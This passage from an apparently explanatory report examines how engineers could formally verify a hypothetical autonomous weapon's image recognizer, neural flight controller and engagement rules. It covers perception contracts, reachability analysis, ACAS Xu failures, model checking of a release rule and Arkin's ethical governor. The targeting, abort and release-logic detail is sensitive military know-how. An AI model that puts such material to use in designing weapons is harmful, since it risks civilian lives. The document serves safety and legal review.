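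MetaRoom uses a dense cloud of points measured in a room to calculate what a camera would see after a small movement. The underlying research represents the movement as a single number. The competition version instead takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and lets each pixel vary separately within its range, which discards the connection between pixels that helped in the haze example. The movements can be as small as 0.02 millimeters. At that size, covering one kilometer of a weapon's approach would take 50 million proofs, though the steps could be longer for a distant vehicle because its image changes more slowly.

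### An aircraft that steers by camera

The best-known proof of this kind, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022), concerns whether a small Cessna taxiing at 5 meters per second stays on the runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the direction it is pointing from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns those estimates into a steering angle.

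They took 10,000 flight simulator images along a 200-meter stretch of one runway and used them to train a GAN to generate the view from any position and heading. Two more inputs to the GAN controlled other variation, such as whether a centerline dash was visible. The GAN's generator was too complex for the verifier, so they trained a smaller network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. They joined this network to the controller and divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They then used these angles to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach from each cell.

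The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees reaches an area near the centerline within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outward, probably because it had no room left to turn.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the proof used 8-by-16-pixel grayscale versions of the original 200-by-360-pixel color pictures. Each version has 128 values, and the example weapon's camera supplies 9,600 times as many. Katz and colleagues found that the generator drew flawed images when its two extra inputs were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8. This was sensible, but a reviewer cannot tell which views of the runway it removed.

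Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that such noise inputs have no physical meaning, so a range of them corresponds to no clear range of conditions. They trained a generator whose inputs are physical quantities instead. They then tried to prove that a car with a 32 by 32 pixel camera image stops before it hits an obstacle, for 10,000 cells of distance and speed:

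| Generator and method | Proved safe | Failure found | Unsettled | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN, method of Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN, method of Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Color generator with physical inputs | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

They had so far analyzed only three of the unsettled cells in the last row. For the color images, they replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. In about ten GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original. But the simpler network estimated distances less accurately, with an average error of 0.38 meters compared with 0.17 for the original. A weapons developer who chose a recognizer because it was easy to verify might accept a similar loss of accuracy.

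### Perception contracts

Hsieh and colleagues took a different route, which requires no image generator in the proof. They limit how wrong the perception network may be in each region of operation and prove that the vehicle stays safe within those limits. Later work calls such a limit a perception contract. For each true state *x*, a contract *M* gives a set *M*(*x*) of permitted estimates, and it must meet two conditions:

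- **Conformance:** for every state and every environment in the stated range, the network's estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe whichever estimates in *M*(*x*) it receives.

Software can prove correctness, which depends on the controller and the vehicle's motion and involves no images. Researchers measure conformance on samples because it depends on how the network responds to real scenes.

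For the example weapon, a contract might allow an error of 20 meters in a radar's estimated position at distances up to 1,000 meters, and 60 meters beyond that. To keep attacks at least 500 meters from a listed hospital, the engagement layer would then enforce a distance of 520 or 560 meters, depending on how far away the radar is. The extra distance would cover any position error the contract allows.

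*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera under varying daylight and sun angles. The algorithm removed lighting conditions in which it could not prove a safe landing. Surprisingly, these included some at almost normal brightness, where glare from the sun hid the runway markings. In the remaining conditions, 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates met the contract. For a drone flying through gates in fog and dim light, the figure was 72.4%.

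The proof would apply to the real perception software only if conformance were 100%, so neither result proves that a flight would be safe. The aircraft met the safety requirement in all 30 simulated landings under the approved conditions, but in one of them it left the region it was calculated to stay in. Li and colleagues also warn that the measured percentages hold only if conditions in use resemble those they sampled.

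The method found conditions to avoid. Eight of ten simulated landings outside the approved lighting failed, as did 19 of 20 drone flights outside the approved conditions. A legal reviewer could use results like these to restrict when commanders may launch a weapon, even without a complete proof.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used contracts to correct camera errors during simulated drives in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. The corrections prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 scenarios that had previously ended in one. They suggest that imperfect conformance may explain the other 12. Researchers have also begun to use images from outside simulators, and *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025) includes a landing system tested on Google Earth images.

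### Searching a simulator for failures

Engineers can also use a simulator to find mistakes without proving anything. In Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, an engineer might specify a bus on a country road, 500 to 1,500 meters away, at any time of day. Software generates many scenes that fit the description, and a simulator renders them. VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, searches such scenes for counterexamples, meaning scenes in which the system fails. Hsieh and colleagues describe this search, called falsification, as VerifAI's focus. If it finds no counterexamples, the engineers know only that the system did not fail in the scenes they tried.

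The search can use more realistic images than a proof can, because it only needs to run the simulator, so engineers can choose the most detailed one available. A verifier has to calculate bounds through every operation in the generator, which keeps the generator small and its images crude. Searching also takes less computation. Akinwande and colleagues found most of the failures in their braking system by random sampling, before the computationally intensive analysis began. The weapon's engineers should therefore search first and attempt a proof only where the search finds nothing.

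### A claim about the example weapon

Suppose the engineers build a generator for one model of radar vehicle, on farmland in clear daylight. The angle is 0 degrees when the camera faces the front of the vehicle and increases toward one side. They try to prove:

**For every distance from 500 to 1,500 meters and every angle from 0 to 30 degrees, the recognizer gives the generated image a radar score of at least 0.9.**

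Cells of 10 meters by 1 degree would divide this range into 3,000 cases, fewer than for the taxiing aircraft. Image size is the obstacle, because none of the proofs described above used images larger than 64 by 64 pixels. A vehicle that is 60 pixels long at 500 meters would fit in an image that size, so the engineers could verify the network on a small cut-out instead of the whole picture. They would then need separate evidence that the weapon places the cut-out correctly.

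Even a successful proof would leave out much of what the weapon will meet:

| Outside the claim | What can happen |
|---|---|
| The last 500 meters | The weapon flies for 10 more seconds without a guarantee |
| Other viewing directions | The claim covers 30 of 360 degrees, so the score may drop from the side or rear |
| Nets, paint and mud | The weapon may miss a lawful target |
| Battle damage | A damaged radar may go unrecognized, while a wreck that still looks intact will score as a radar |
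| Decoys | A decoy that produces the same images will get the same high scores |
| Civilian lookalikes | A crane truck may also score above 0.9 |

The experiments above concerned aircraft, cars, drones and a farm robot, in settings where no one was trying to deceive them. None tested nets, battle damage or decoys.

The last row matters most for distinction. The claim requires high scores for radar vehicles but puts no limit on the scores of other objects. To protect the school bus, the engineers need a generator that draws buses and a proof that those buses score below 0.9. They would need the same for crane trucks, combine harvesters and every other vehicle the user should expect in the square. They can add vehicles to this list, but they cannot prove that it is complete.

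A counterexample to the bus claim would be easy to investigate. It might be a distance of 840 meters and an angle of 12 degrees, and the engineers could photograph a real bus from that position. With a counterexample made of arbitrary pixel changes, they would first have to work out whether any real scene could produce those changes.

### How closely the generated images match real ones

Since the proof covers only generated images, its value depends on how well those images represent the camera's view. Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. For one of their two candidate generators, many of these distances were large. That generator drew only the stretches of runway between the centerline dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered views of the dashes. They used the other generator.

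Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulator images not used in training. One of their measures, structural similarity, is 1 for identical images. Their color generator scored 0.823, against 0.489 for an earlier GAN. The grayscale GAN for which they settled all 10,000 cells scored only 0.449, so their most complete set of proofs concerns images that don't look much like the road. They observe that the GANs matched the average brightness of the scene but lost its structure.

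These scores are averages over samples, so they may not reveal that a type of image is missing, and a single missing type can undermine a claim about every image. They also compare the generator with a simulator, which may differ from a real camera. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) still calls the gap between simulation and reality a major challenge for drone perception. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces.

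Katz and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining generated images with small pixel changes. The verifier would then prove the property for every image within a distance *r* of a generated one, including any real photograph that close. However, if a generator for the weapon's camera is wrong by 8 steps in every color value, the real images are much too far away for the L2 certificates described earlier to cover. Engineers could photograph real vehicles and report what share of the pictures fell within *r*, but that share would be a test result that applied only to conditions like those in which they took the photographs.

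### The UN dispute over "realistic simulations"

The UN expert group argued in 2026 over whether simulations should count as evidence about autonomous weapons. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objected in *Box IV* (2026) to the draft's reference to testing based on "realistic simulations". It cautioned that such tests can give only indications of how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and are unreliable for more complex systems.

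By the final session, paragraph 40(a) no longer included the word "realistic", and Australia asked to restore it. According to the United Nations transcript, the Australian delegate said realistic simulations help give confidence in a system and inform the judgment needed to use it lawfully. Mexico also wanted the wording, on the grounds that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine called evaluation based on realistic simulations pivotal and said the simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

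The United Kingdom doubted that every weapon needs simulations and proposed the wording "when necessary". Spain preferred to mention only testing and evaluation. Utrecht University's delegate suggested first describing the goal, which is to assess performance in "representative and anticipated operational environments", and presenting simulation as one possible method.

Stop Killer Robots is right about the limits of simulation, though its distinction between simple and complex systems does not quite fit the example weapon. The recognizer is deterministic, but its behavior is hard to predict because images vary in ways that a simulator may leave out. Australia's position is also reasonable, since a simulated bus that scores as a radar is a warning that engineers can check. But "realistic" sets no standard by itself. Both color generators in the braking study were meant to depict the same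 road, yet their structural similarity scores were 0.489 and 0.823. Utrecht's wording would help a reviewer more, because it leads to questions that engineers can answer with photographs, namely which of the conditions expected in the square the simulator represented and how the recognizer scored real vehicles in them.

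## Proving where a weapon under neural control can go

The example weapon's flight controller takes a few measured quantities as input instead of images, so it avoids the recognizer's problems of size and specification. It is still difficult to verify because each steering command changes the weapon's position, which determines the next command. To prove that the weapon stays inside its square, engineers have to analyze the controller and the vehicle together, as a closed loop.

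### Following every possible flight at once

A simulation follows one flight from one starting state. Closed-loop reachability follows a whole set of states, which must contain every possible flight:

1. Start with the set of allowed starting states, such as every position within 100 meters of an entry point and every heading within 5 degrees of north.
2. Calculate bounds on the commands the network can give for any state in the set, using the methods for single networks described earlier.
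3. Push the set through the equations of motion for one control period, allowing every command within those bounds.
4. Check that no state along the way is in the forbidden set, which here is everything outside the square.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the time is up.

For a weapon in level flight at a constant 50 meters per second, the equations can be simple. If *θ* is the heading, measured from east, the weapon moves east at 50 cos *θ* meters per second and north at 50 sin *θ*, and the command sets how fast *θ* changes.

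The exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute, so the software computes a larger set that contains it. If the larger set stays inside the square, so does the weapon. If it crosses the boundary, the engineers don't yet know whether the weapon could leave the square or the software overestimated where it could go.

### How loose bounds accumulate

A vehicle with one coordinate, *x*, shows how quickly a calculation can become too loose. Its controller steers it back toward zero, and *x*′ is its position one step later:

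*x*′ = *x* + 0.5*u*, with *u* = ReLU(−*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

The two ReLUs combine to give *u* = −*x*, so *x*′ = 0.5*x*, and the vehicle halves its distance from zero at every step. If *x* starts anywhere from −1 to 1, the true next set is [−0.5, 0.5].

With interval bounds, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so *u* lies between −1 and 1, and *x*′ between −1.5 and 1.5. This calculation ignores the fact that *u* depends on *x*, so it allows for a vehicle at 1 that steers further away from zero. Engineers call this the dependency problem. The error carries into the next step, where the interval grows by half again, to [−2.25, 2.25]. After ten steps the calculated set reaches from about −58 to 58, although the vehicle is within 0.001 of zero.

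The remedy is to use a set shape that preserves the connection. A zonotope describes a set by a center and a few shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Write *x* = *e*₁. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) always lies between 0.5*x* and 0.5*x* + 0.5, and a similar pair of lines encloses ReLU(−*x*). Subtracting gives *u* = −*e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂, where *e*₂ stands for the approximation error. Then

*x*′ = *e*₁ + 0.5(−*e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂) = 0.5*e*₁ + 0.25*e*₂

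which lies between −0.75 and 0.75. This is still wider than the true set, but it shrinks at each step instead of growing.

Star sets add linear constraints on the unknowns, such as *e*₁ ≥ 0, so the software can cut a set exactly at the bend of a ReLU. In this example, that gives the true answer. Taylor models describe the set with a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. They suit curved motion, which the weapon's equations describe with sines and cosines. More precise shapes take more computation, and repeated splitting can turn one set into thousands of pieces.

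### Results from the 2026 competition

Since 2019, researchers have compared tools for this task in a yearly exercise, separate from the competition for single networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The systems had up to 12 state variables, and the controllers had no more than about a thousand neurons. Seven of the results give a fair picture:

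| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved a safe distance |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 s | Three tools proved that it stays within limits |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved that it reaches and holds its altitude |
| Simple airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | Two tools proved it |
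| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, from a reduced starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool settled it |

The pole benchmark is harder than it looks because its controller acts 50 times a second, so errors can accumulate over 500 steps. The tool CORA proved it only after cutting each range of starting values to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original set by volume. For the docking spacecraft, simulations suggested that the controller was safe, but CORA's calculated set "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit in the specification, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

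Nobody proved a full benchmark that covered more than 20 seconds. The example weapon flies for 1,800 seconds, so if its controller acts ten times a second, the analysis needs 18,000 steps. An analysis can follow a set of possible positions for a long time if the set shrinks at each step, but a weapon that searches a large area for targets has no single point toward which its possible positions shrink.

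As with image networks, controllers can be trained in ways that make them easier to verify. The robot benchmark included a second controller, which its developers trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and just over 2 seconds to verify the second.

The tools disagreed about one pendulum controller because they modeled its timing differently. Three proved that the controller meets its specification when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption the same network fails. An engineer who models the timing of a weapon's controller incorrectly could get a valid proof that doesn't apply to the weapon.

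### Certificates without a time limit

The one-coordinate vehicle also suggests a way to avoid calculating all 18,000 steps. After one step from [−1, 1], its calculated set was [−0.75, 0.75], which lies inside the set it started from. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so this one calculation proves that the vehicle never leaves [−1, 1], even though the calculation is inexact. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call such a set forward invariant, and used the idea in a runtime filter that kept an F-16 within altitude and area limits.

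A barrier certificate is a function *B* that marks out an invariant set. A verifier has to prove three things:

- *B* is at most 0 in every starting state.
- *B* is greater than 0 in every forbidden state.
- If *B* is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the next control period, and at every moment in between.

Together these imply that the system never reaches a forbidden state. For the vehicle, *B*(*x*) = *x*² − 1 works if every position above 1 or below −1 is forbidden.

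A Lyapunov certificate is a function that is zero at a goal, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. It shows that the system approaches the goal and avoids unsafe states. For the vehicle, *V*(*x*) = *x*² works because each step divides *V* by four.

Finding *B* for the example weapon takes more thought, because a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop at a boundary. Suppose its tightest turn has a radius of 400 meters. If it flies straight at an edge of the square from 300 meters away, no controller can keep it inside. If it approaches at an angle *φ* to the edge, it uses up 400(1 − cos *φ*) meters before it is flying parallel. For a single edge at distance *d*, engineers could therefore try

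*B* = 400(1 − cos *φ*) − *d*

plus a small margin for the distance flown between commands. At 90 degrees the weapon must begin its turn 400 meters from the edge, and at 60 degrees 200 meters. The corners need a stricter rule, since turning away from one edge may point the weapon at another. The verifier then has to show that the network actually turns hard enough in every state where it must.

When no formula for a certificate is obvious, researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate and then try to verify it. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, notes that certificates flexible enough to fit complicated systems are hard to verify. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) says that most methods assume full knowledge of the system and many use logic solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

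Researchers still work with small systems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition for single networks included safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each proof had to cover the entire bounded state space. The example weapon's position, heading and speed would fit within six variables, but a realistic model that includes altitude, bank angle and wind might not.

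### The collision-avoidance networks that passed most of their tests

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, illustrates the difference between verifying a network and verifying a closed loop. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), its original table of turn advisories took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained networks to imitate the table in about 3 megabytes.

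*Reluplex* (2017) checked ten input-output properties of the 45 networks, though most properties applied to only some of them. One property requires the advice "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Of 171 network-property pairs, the verifier proved that the property held in 130, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time on 5. Thirty-five of the violations concerned one property, and the researchers later judged them acceptable because the networks are meant to favor repeating their previous advice. The other violation was a real inconsistency with the table, to be fixed by retraining.

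None of the ten properties specifies that the aircraft do not collide. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) pointed out that a safety guarantee has to account for how the aircraft move. The 2020 paper noted that nobody had yet proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting state.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply that proof. To make the problem as easy for the system as they reasonably could, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. A system that is unsafe under these conditions can hardly be safe under worse ones.

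They worked backward from near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all of these into about 1.27 million cases. For each case, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which proves the case impossible, or until they reached a valid start, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. To keep the number of checks finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks.

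The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the near collisions still occurred. In one, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system creates the danger by turning it back.

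Simulation would have been a poor way to find some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none.

For part of the range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they did prove that the version with rounded inputs is safe under the same ideal assumptions. The proof does not extend to the original networks, though a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so these results do not show that later versions are unsafe.

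The case shows that proofs about a component need not prove the outcome. Reluplex verified that none of the 42 networks it checked ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. That property can hold even if the aircraft turns too late or in the wrong direction. Likewise, a weapons contractor could prove that a flight controller always commands a turn near the edge of the square, and the weapon might still fly out.

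### Deriving the component's property from the outcome

Proofs about a single network can still be enough if engineers derive the property from the vehicle's motion instead of choosing one that sounds sensible. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start with a control envelope, a rule stating which actions are permitted in each state. They prove from the equations of motion that any controller obeying the rule stays safe indefinitely. A verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses a permitted action while the system is inside its invariant set.

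They applied this to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with 270 neurons. For an intruder in level flight, two of the networks were safe and six were not. In one failure, the system told the pilot to climb, then to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later. The two safe networks also failed in some cases when the intruder was climbing or descending. The proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advice, as did the earlier work on the envelope.

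The barrier function above could serve the same purpose for the example weapon. It determines how hard the weapon must turn at each distance and angle, and engineers would verify that the network meets that requirement.

### Claims about area, altitude and abort

These methods suit claims about where the weapon can be and how it moves. The most useful claim is that the weapon stays inside the square. If the recognizer supplies the point the weapon steers toward, the engineers can prove that the weapon stays inside wherever in the square that point lies. The result then holds even if the recognizer has chosen the wrong object. The military drawback is that the weapon could approach a radar close to an edge only from certain directions.

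*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) shows how to compute the starting states from which a robot steered by laser measurements would never hit an obstacle. A similar calculation for the weapon would give its user a map of permitted entry points and headings, which is probably easier to follow in the field than a theorem.

A simpler claim of the same type is that the weapon stays above a minimum altitude, such as 300 meters, until the engagement layer permits an attack. Proving it requires a model of how the weapon climbs and descends, but the forbidden set is just a range of heights.

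For an abort, the reviewers need to know how late an order can arrive and still work. Suppose the weapon is flying level, straight at its target, and begins its tightest turn at distance *D*. Its closest approach to the target is then

√(*D*² + 400²) − 400 meters

If the weapon begins to abort 300 meters from the target, six seconds before impact, it misses by 100 meters, but if it begins at 100 meters, it misses by only 12. The specification given earlier allowed two seconds for an abort, and the weapon travels 100 meters in that time. A weapon could therefore meet the specification and still pass close enough to injure people beside the target if it crashed or its warhead went off. Reviewers should ask for a minimum miss distance as well as a reaction time, and the commander should know that the duty to cancel an attack may be impossible to carry out in the last few seconds.

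The claims about area and duration support each other. A reachability proof for 1,800 seconds does not cover a weapon that keeps flying after its clock fails, but an invariant set does, as long as the vehicle behaves as the model assumes. Either proof would give the user firm grounds for assessing possible strikes only within one 10 km by 10 km area, which is much of what the ICRC wants from such limits. But the reachable set consists of positions, headings and speeds. If the radar and the school bus are both in the square, the weapon can reach either, and the proof holds whichever it hits.

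## Model checking engagement rules and ethical governors

Whether the example weapon attacks the radar or the bus depends on its rule-based engagement layer. This layer is the part of the weapon best suited to proof because it contains no neural network and has few enough states for a computer to examine them all.

### Checking the release rule

Model checking is an exhaustive automatic search of a system's possible states for a violation of a rule. Suppose the engagement layer has four modes:

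- Searching: the weapon looks for targets. If it has a target that is labeled a radar and lies inside the square, and no abort has arrived, the mode changes to Ready.
- Ready: the warhead's safety circuit powers up, and the mode changes to Releasing.
- Releasing: the software gives the command that arms the warhead, and the mode changes to Diving.
- Diving: the weapon flies into the target.

The software runs in 0.1-second steps. In each step, it records the latest inputs and then changes mode if its instructions require it. It keeps a record of any abort it receives for the rest of the flight.

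The engineers want to prove that a release never occurs unless the target is labeled a radar, the target lies inside the area, and no abort has arrived. In linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, they write:

**□(releasing → radar ∧ inside ∧ ¬abort)**

The box means "at every step", the arrow "implies", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not". The model checker tests the formula on every possible run.

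Four modes and three yes-or-no inputs give at most 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. Starting from launch, the checker follows every possible change of the inputs until it finds no new state. It reaches 24 states, and seven of them break the rule. One of the shortest routes to a violation is this counterexample:

| Step | Inputs recorded | Mode after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No radar label, no abort | Searching |
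| 2 | Radar label, inside the square, no abort | Ready |
| 3 | Radar label, inside the square, abort received | Releasing |

The software checks for an abort order when it leaves the Searching state and never checks again, so an order that arrives in the next tenth of a second has no effect. A tester who sent one abort order at a random moment in each 30-minute flight would land in that interval about once in 18,000 flights.

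To repair the fault, the engineers change the instruction for Ready. If the target still has its radar label and lies inside the square, and no abort has arrived, the mode changes to Releasing. Otherwise it returns to Searching. The checker now reaches 17 states: seven in Searching, one in Ready, one in Releasing and eight in Diving. All three conditions hold in the single Releasing state, which proves the rule. The proof holds only if the software reads its inputs and releases within the same step. If a programmer later splits these into two steps, the fault returns.

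The engineers can add the 30-minute limit as a clock that counts whole seconds from 0 to 1,800. This raises the maximum to 57,632 states, which a computer can still check easily. But every further yes-or-no input doubles that maximum, a problem known as state explosion.

A proof about a model of the software also does not show that the programmers implemented the model correctly. Some checkers avoid this problem by checking the program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes one, AJPF, which checks the code that a decision-making program will run in operation. It does this beforehand, so the check does not slow the program down.

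### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for putting the laws of war into such a layer is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin and two colleagues described a prototype in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

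The governor works from a list of constraints, which are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, a force's orders on when it may fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. One prohibition, for example, applies if the system has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The rules of engagement can differ from mission to mission, but changing the constraints that encode the laws of war requires two-key permission.

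The governor allows an attack only if it violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. Otherwise the governor replaces the attack with a nonlethal action, usually continuing the mission, and reports which constraint was responsible. If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination with the least expected harm. It then uses a table to determine whether that harm is acceptable given the target's "military necessity", which is rated from 1 to 5.

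Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers attended a funeral in a cemetery inside a permitted kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, and it allowed the attack even though people in the taxi might die. The demonstrations used hypothetical weapon data and covered only selected scenarios, so they did not prove that the governor would handle every case correctly.

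### Proofs about choosing the least bad plan

The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have worked with several colleagues on proofs for similar software. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), one of the group's early papers, presents an agent for a civilian unmanned aircraft, meaning a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Arkin's governor blocks any attack it classifies as unethical, whereas this agent may choose an unethical plan, but only if every other plan is at least as bad.

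They programmed three emergencies: a brake failure on the runway, an intruding aircraft that matches every evasive turn, and low fuel. They verified the agent's choices only for the intruder emergency. The model checker explored every order in which the agent could try its evasive plans, with each plan either succeeding or failing. It proved four properties, one for each ethical concern, such as avoiding collisions with aircraft. Together, these properties show that if the agent chose a plan that violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each proof took 21 to 25 seconds.

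A proof that the agent always obeys its ranking of outcomes would succeed even if the ranking were in the wrong order. In the brake-failure scenario, the paper's text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the worst outcome and damage to the agent's own aircraft as the least bad, but the printed program has these ranks reversed. Under the paper's own definition, that program would continue straight toward the manned aircraft. The reversal is probably a slip in the printed version, since the paper reports that the agent turned left.

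A second experiment assesses a robot's decisions separately from their results. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) put a simulated robot and two simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. A "consequence engine" predicted the outcome of each possible action and kept only the least harmful actions. To verify the engine separately, they gave it four actions and had the model checker assign every combination of four possible bad outcomes to each, for a total of 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will leave a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

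On the grid, however, one of the two people still had about a 72% probability of falling into the hole. By the time the robot could detect that this person was in danger, the hole was between them. The engine evaluated only one action at a time, so it could not avoid moves that would later leave it with only bad options. A weapon that evaluates each attack separately would have the same limitation.

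These systems are small because the number of states grows quickly. In later work with humanoid robots, Dennis, Fisher and two roboticists verified a program that ranked tasks by a version of Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions about how the tasks compare, for example that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Even then, the model had about 1.7 million states, and each proof took 64 to 76 hours.

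### False labels

The abstract of *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) states the main condition on all these results, which is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Similarly, "radar" in the release rule means whatever the recognizer labels a radar. If the recognizer labels the school bus a radar, the weapon can go from Searching to Ready to Releasing without breaking the rule. The model checker will not report a fault, because the engagement layer has done what the engineers specified.

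Arkin's governor has the same dependence. Its perception software assigns each target a class, such as combatant, and a measure of certainty, which the governor compares with a threshold set before the mission. The 2009 paper calls accurate target identification a major assumption, which Arkin believes technology can eventually meet.

The conditions on area, time and abort do not depend on the label, so they still limit where and when the weapon can attack the mislabeled bus.

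### Conflicting rules, missing cases and thresholds

Even with perfect labels, the rules can be wrong. In the repaired engagement layer, nothing in Diving responds to an abort. The release rule still holds because it concerns only the moment of release. The engineers need a second rule, that the weapon always turns away from the target within two seconds of an abort, and a fifth mode in which it makes that turn. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a rule language that makes people think about such cases, with "unless" for exceptions and "within ... otherwise" for deadlines. In that language, the rule might require the weapon to turn away within two seconds or otherwise disarm the warhead.

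The new rule can conflict with the boundary. If the weapon is diving at a radar 100 meters from the edge of the square, turning away may take it outside. Doing nothing resolves a conflict between firing and holding fire, but a munition already in its dive does not have that option. A model checker can find such states if engineers use it to check that every reachable state has at least one action that satisfies all the rules. Someone then has to decide which rule takes priority. Dennis and colleagues describe the same difficulty for an aircraft in two situations at once, each with its own ranking of ethical concerns. If two concerns are not ranked against each other, the agent cannot determine which violation is worse.

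A rule can also have consequences that the people who wrote it did not foresee. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart-home program that had to evacuate people from a fire at night. The program followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Its developers had given lights a small negative value because they use electricity. People needed light to leave the house, so the program treated the lights as a bad means to a good end and would not evacuate anyone. Dennis and Fisher conclude that engineers have to check both that the software follows its rules and that the rules produce the right choice in specific scenarios. It is not enough for the people concerned to approve the rules, because they could easily have missed this consequence.

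The example weapon's engineers should also check that a release is possible at all. A weapon that never attacks satisfies every prohibition, so every proof would still succeed if a mistake made the conditions for release contradictory.

The governor's thresholds can be wrong too, and a proof that the software follows its table would not show that the table matches the law, as with the proportionality formula of Kwik and colleagues. The table allows no collateral damage for a target at necessity level 1, a low amount at level 2, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin's team set the convoy at level 2. The risk to the people in the taxi would have blocked the attack at level 1, while even the highest category of harm would never count as excessive at level 5.

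### Recent work on formal rules of engagement

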